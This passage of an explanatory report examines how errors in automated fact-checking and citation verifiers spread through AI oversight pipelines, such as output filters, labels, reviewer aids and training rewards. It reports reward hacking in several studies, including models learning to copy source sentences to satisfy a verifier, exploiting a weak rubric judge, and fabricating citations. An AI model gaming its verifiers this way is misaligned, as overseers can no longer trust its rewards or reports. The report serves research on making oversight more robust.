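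The rules did not prevent the opposite error either. When the system searched all of Wikipedia, it gave a verdict of supported or refuted to 48 of the 65 FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims labelled as lacking enough information, up from 15 with the small collections. Most of these claims had no evidence on their subject in the small collections, but the Wikipedia search gave the judge pages that discussed it. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether those pages justified the verdicts, so some of the 48 could be errors in the dataset's labels rather than the system's verdicts.

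## Effects on AI oversight pipelines

AI systems produce far more text than people can check, so developers use verifiers to help with oversight. They can use a verdict to filter answers before users see them, label training data for another detector, guide human reviewers, or reward the model itself during training. The table shows how one error affects each use. In the source, Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar, but the verifier accepted "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power".

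| Use of the verdict | What happens to the false claim |
|---|---|
| Filter on output | The user receives it, perhaps with a mark showing that it passed a check. |
| Label for another detector | The detector learns from it as an example of a supported claim. |
| Aid to a reviewer | The reviewer sees "supported" and may spend the time on other claims. |
| Reward in training | The model earns a reward for it and may write more claims like it. |

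One verifier can do several of these jobs at once. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers questions and quotes a web page in support. The researchers trained a reward model on human judgements, including whether the quotation supported the answer, and used its scores to train GopherCite, to choose among candidate answers, and to withhold weak ones. On one question set, withholding the lowest-scoring third raised the share of the remaining answers that raters found plausible and supported from 80% to 90%. A blind spot in the reward model would have affected all three uses.

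### What survives a filter

A filter removes the errors it can detect, so the errors that remain are mostly of the kinds it misses. In Verma's legal citation test, GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 99.8% of citations to an unrelated case and 59.8% of citations to the wrong page of the right case on court opinions. It also flagged 13.1% of valid citations. Suppose a filter with those rates checks 1,000 citations, of which 50 are to an unrelated case and 50 are to the wrong page of the right case.

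| Citations | Before the filter | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 50 | 49.9 | 0.1 |
| Wrong page | 50 | 29.9 | 20.1 |
| Valid | 900 | 117.9 | 782.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 197.7 | 802.3 |

The filter removes about 80% of the errors and lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.5%. But wrong pages go from half of the errors to more than 99% of them. Even if the errors had started as 90 unrelated cases and 10 wrong pages, wrong pages would still be about 96% of the remaining errors.

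The reviewer would find about 118 of the 198 flagged citations valid. This calculation uses rates for wrong pages, and the rates for wrong relations could be quite different.

The errors that reach the filter can also depend on how an AI system works. *Cited but Not Verified* varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two research agents could make. As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims with factual support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, an average drop of about 42 percentage points. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout.

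Part of the drop may come from the measurement. A language model judged factual support, and the program that matched claims to citations applied each citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. If more searching led to longer passages, the program could have paired more sentences with pages the agent had not cited for them.

### A second check with the same errors

A developer might run a second filter on everything the first one passes. If the second filter had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, only about 8 of the 20 wrong pages would get past both, but there would be about 102 more false alarms. If it missed exactly the same citations as the first, all 20 would get past both.

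Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found errors close to the second case when one model filled every role. They compared a single judge with a procedure they call a Tribunal:

1. Two roles propose findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation from the evidence.
2. A program checks that the quotations are genuine.
3. An auditor judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing how the proposer interpreted it.
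4. A program derives a verdict from the findings that the auditor confirms, or abstains if there are none.

In an early test on 100 claims, the same small model served as the judge and filled every role in the Tribunal. The Tribunal reached verdicts on 50 claims and got 22 wrong. The judge was also wrong on all 22.

Giving the auditor's role to a model from another company didn't solve the problem. In a larger test, with 300 claims and the same evidence for every procedure, Pavlíček and colleagues measured how often two systems were right or wrong together, beyond what their accuracy alone would predict:

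error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree here when both are right or both are wrong about a claim. An agreement score of 0 means their errors coincide no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means they always err on the same claims. The judges based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.78, while two Qwen models of different sizes scored 0.52. When the Qwen 27B judge was wrong and the Tribunal reached a verdict, the Tribunal was also wrong in 24 of 52 cases with a Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with a Gemma auditor. That difference is within the margin of error, and it provides no evidence that using an auditor from a different model family made the check more independent.

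The extra roles still had some value. Replacing the judge's verdict with the Tribunal's whenever the Tribunal reached one raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points, although it also overturned six to eight correct verdicts in each arrangement. The gain was largest when the 27B model proposed findings and the 9B model audited them, the arrangement whose errors overlapped least with the judge's. But this brought the 27B judge to 186 correct verdicts, the same number the 9B judge had reached alone. Asking the 9B judge five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, raised its total to 196.

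A shared detail can mislead several roles in turn. In one case, the claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the researchers had withheld the relevant evidence. One of the remaining passages, written for an unrelated claim, mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted it as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed that it identified the claim's source as a prank website. The quotation was genuine, so the program issued a verdict of "refuted". The passage and the claim had only the number 365 in common, so the mistake is much the same as in a false acceptance, though here it produced a false refutation. A 27B auditor rejected the same finding.

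### What a human reviewer receives

A reviewer can correct a verifier's mistake only if the material they see reveals it, and the verifier's explanation may hide it instead. When GPT-5 accepted wrong pages in Verma's test, it often described them as containing words that weren't there. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which readers given a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers given none, and in which retrieved passages were a safer aid.

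Reviewers can also miss bad citations when no verifier is involved. Verma describes a 2025 California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the court refused to award the opposing lawyers money as a sanction for fabricated citations. The opposing lawyers hadn't reported the citations and seemed to have learned of them only after the court raised the issue.

GopherCite gives the reader a quotation instead of an explanation, and its software ensures that the quoted words appear on the source page. But Menick and colleagues found that a supported answer could still be false. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

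When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quotation mentions both the drink and wings, but it describes an advertising slogan, while the answer presents the claim as fact. Raters had instructions to accept evidence only if it convinced them that the whole answer was true, yet they marked this answer as supported. Menick and colleagues note that requiring a supporting quotation encourages such answers, because a true answer would need a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow, and such a page is hard to find.

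The GopherCite paper also describes problems that would remain even with careful raters. A system can quote one study and leave out several that failed to replicate its result. GopherCite also gives only one quotation per answer, while some claims need several, or an argument connecting them. For example, genuine quotations about the lawsuit and the factory closure wouldn't support the false claim that one caused the other.

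They suggest debate as a remedy, with a second AI system looking for quotations against the claim. The Tribunal has a challenger role that does much the same, but its results varied with the model used as auditor and changed little when other models proposed the findings. Even when an opponent finds the right quotation, someone still has to judge what it proves.

### Verdicts as labels

Automatic labels let researchers study far more output than people could check, but the verifier's errors end up in the results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured how large those errors can be. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi preregistered the study, fixing its hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

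A program that looked up citations in databases of research papers and court opinions agreed with a human labeller on only 46% of a sample of 50, partly because the databases don't cover every real work. Adding a language-model judge with web search raised agreement to 96%. But labelling every citation real would have scored 88%, since that share of the sample was real. On a harder sample of 150, the combined system's weighted accuracy was 71.9%, against 54.6% for labelling every citation real. One person, Naboulsi, did all the human labelling in both checks.

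The judge's labeling also shifted during the run. It marked 36.9% of citations as fabricated in the first part and about half in the rest, although the mix of citations had barely changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift had produced the main result, but a developer who used such labels to track a model over time could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model.

The main result concerns post-training, the stages that turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Naboulsi compared twelve open-weight models from before and after these stages. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

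| Models | Plain question | Question that asks for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| After post-training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, or 41.5 after Naboulsi added three more models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised the rate much less. A separate model, trained only on surface features of citations, rated the post-trained answer higher in 86% of pairs, almost entirely because it had more citations. A reward that counted sources without checking them would therefore favour these answers. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, since the models may just have been following the instruction to cite something.

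The labels had a category for real works that don't support the claim, but no citation in the judged data received that label. The study therefore can't show how often the models cited a real source for a wrong relation. Naboulsi trained a probe on these labels, and it separated one model's fabricated citations from its real ones well, with an AUC-ROC of 88.6% on new questions. But the probe had no labelled example of a real source cited for a false claim. The entity-level probes described earlier had a similar limitation, with few labels for false relations between real names.

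### Citation judges as reward models

When a verifier supplies the reward, the balance between its false acceptances and false rejections affects what the model learns. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as possible judges for training research agents to cite. The test used one long report on 25 topics, with errors planted in about 60% of its cited claims. Of the resulting 624 pairs of claim and citation, 115 (18.4%) had a citation that supported the claim. Six language models proposed the labels, and a person reviewed them all.

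The judges' F1 scores on factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. The margins of error all overlap, so it is unclear which judge is best. Leung and colleagues plot the two error rates but give numbers for only a few of them, so most of the rates below are calculated from whole-number counts that reproduce the published F1 and kappa.

| Judge | F1 | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
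| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 3% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 3% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 5% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 14% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 2% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 2% | 47% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same F1, but GPT-5.4-mini accepts about seven times as many unsupported claims, and Gemini rejects more than twice as many supported ones. If each accepted claim earns a reward of 1, the average reward from GPT-5.4-mini is 0.82 for supported claims and 0.14 for unsupported ones. The averages from Gemini are 0.55 and 0.02. The gap is larger for GPT-5.4-mini (0.68 against 0.53), so it could look like the better model for supplying rewards in training.

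Those averages don't show whether the accepted errors are scattered or follow a pattern that a model could learn. Leung and colleagues report that the judges rejected nearly all the negated claims but only about 86% of the hardest edits, which included crediting something to the wrong person or organisation. Such misattribution is a role error, although the wrong name did not necessarily appear in the source.

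Leung and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about judges rejecting supported claims than accepting unsupported ones, because wrongful rejection was the more common failure on factual support. This advice fits the mix of claims in their report. But training changes the mix, and rare false acceptances can become common if the model learns to produce the claims that the judge wrongly accepts. The benchmark involved no training, so it did not measure this effect, and it contains only one document.

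### Does training against a verifier increase wrong relations?

Researchers have used verifiers this way for several years. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) used an NLI classifier's score as the reward for summaries. For comparison, it also used the classifier to remove training summaries that their articles didn't entail, which left 60% of XSum's training set.

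Filtering training data with a verifier that only compares names could raise the share of claims that state a wrong relation. Suppose that 60% of the claims in a training set are supported, 10% state a wrong relation between names in the source, and 30% include a name that the source lacks. The verifier would delete the last group. Wrong relations would then make up 10 of every 70 remaining claims, or 14%, up from 10%. The share of unsupported claims would fall from 40% to 14%, so the data would look much cleaner.

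Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from their rewards, need not keep those proportions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses the simple case of a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The average reward is then a sum:

average reward = share of correct answers + share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts

During training, the share of correct relations or the share of accepted wrong ones can rise, and the reward alone can't show which did. Both receive the same reward, so it doesn't by itself favour wrong relations. Wrong relations would increase if they were easier to write, or if another part of the reward, such as one for answering every question, made them worthwhile.

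No published study seems to have counted wrong-relation claims before and after training against a factuality verifier. The closest evidence is in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026). Pham, Vu and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck accepted. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on one question set.

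| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (out of 100) | 87.1 | 98.9 |
| Share of words copied from the passages | 38.8% | 72.8% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 |
| Exact-match score (out of 100) | 45.5 | 27.6 |

The model had learned to copy sentences from the source because the verifier rarely rejects them. This is reward hacking, but it probably reduces errors in how entities are related, since a copied sentence usually keeps the source's subject, verb and object. A penalty for copying led the model to decline to answer 64.5% of the questions instead.

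Pham and colleagues then rewarded only supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added something beyond the question. Across four models and five question sets, the error rate of these sentences fell by a median of 38%, as judged by a Gemma model not used in the training. The three other training methods in that comparison also reduced the median error rate. In a human check of one model, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

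Training against this verifier made the models' own sentences more reliable overall, which is evidence against a general increase in false claims. But the researchers didn't sort the remaining errors by type, so wrong relations could still have become more common while total errors fell, as in the arithmetic above. The Gemma judge might also miss the same errors as MiniCheck, given how closely Gemma's errors matched Qwen's in the Tribunal study, though the human check makes it likely that at least some of the improvement is real.

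Other work shows that during training, models can exploit a judge's errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B checking answers against a list of criteria. The reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while the score from a panel of stronger judges improved much less and then levelled off. The gap was smaller with GPT-OSS-120B, but it didn't disappear.

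The effect of a verifier's errors on training depends on their kind as well as their rate. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that training amplified a verifier's false acceptances more when many prompts shared them, although the direction of the change also depended on the size of the training steps. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. Entity overlap could be a shared error, because the same shortcut works for any source that names two companies. But the study concerns the same wrong answer recurring across prompts, and a swapped role looks different in every document, so the finding may not apply.

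*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) offers a model for the missing experiment. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of rules written as code. Seven deliberately weakened verifiers supplied the rewards in separate runs, while an exact verifier scored every output. One weakened verifier lowered the true score in every repetition, compared with training on exact rewards. The same design could test entity overlap:

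1. Generate documents from a table of invented facts, so that a program knows who did what to whom and the model can't answer from memory. Give each document several companies, dates and lawsuits.
2. Write questions about them, including some that the document doesn't answer. A wrong-relation claim may be the easiest way to earn a reward on those.
3. Train copies of one model with four different rewards: an exact checker, a checker that compares only names, an ordinary verifier such as MiniCheck, and the exact checker with random errors added at the name checker's initial rates.
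4. Use the exact checker to count wrong-relation claims throughout training, as a share of the claims that the model wrote itself. Record copying, length and refusals separately.
5. Repeat the comparison on real news articles, with people labelling the relations.

If wrong relations increased with the name checker but not with random errors, the increase would be due to the pattern of the errors, not just their number. The result for MiniCheck would show whether the increase also occurs with a verifier that developers use. If wrong relations increased only with the name checker, MiniCheck would be catching enough of them to prevent an increase, at least in documents this simple.
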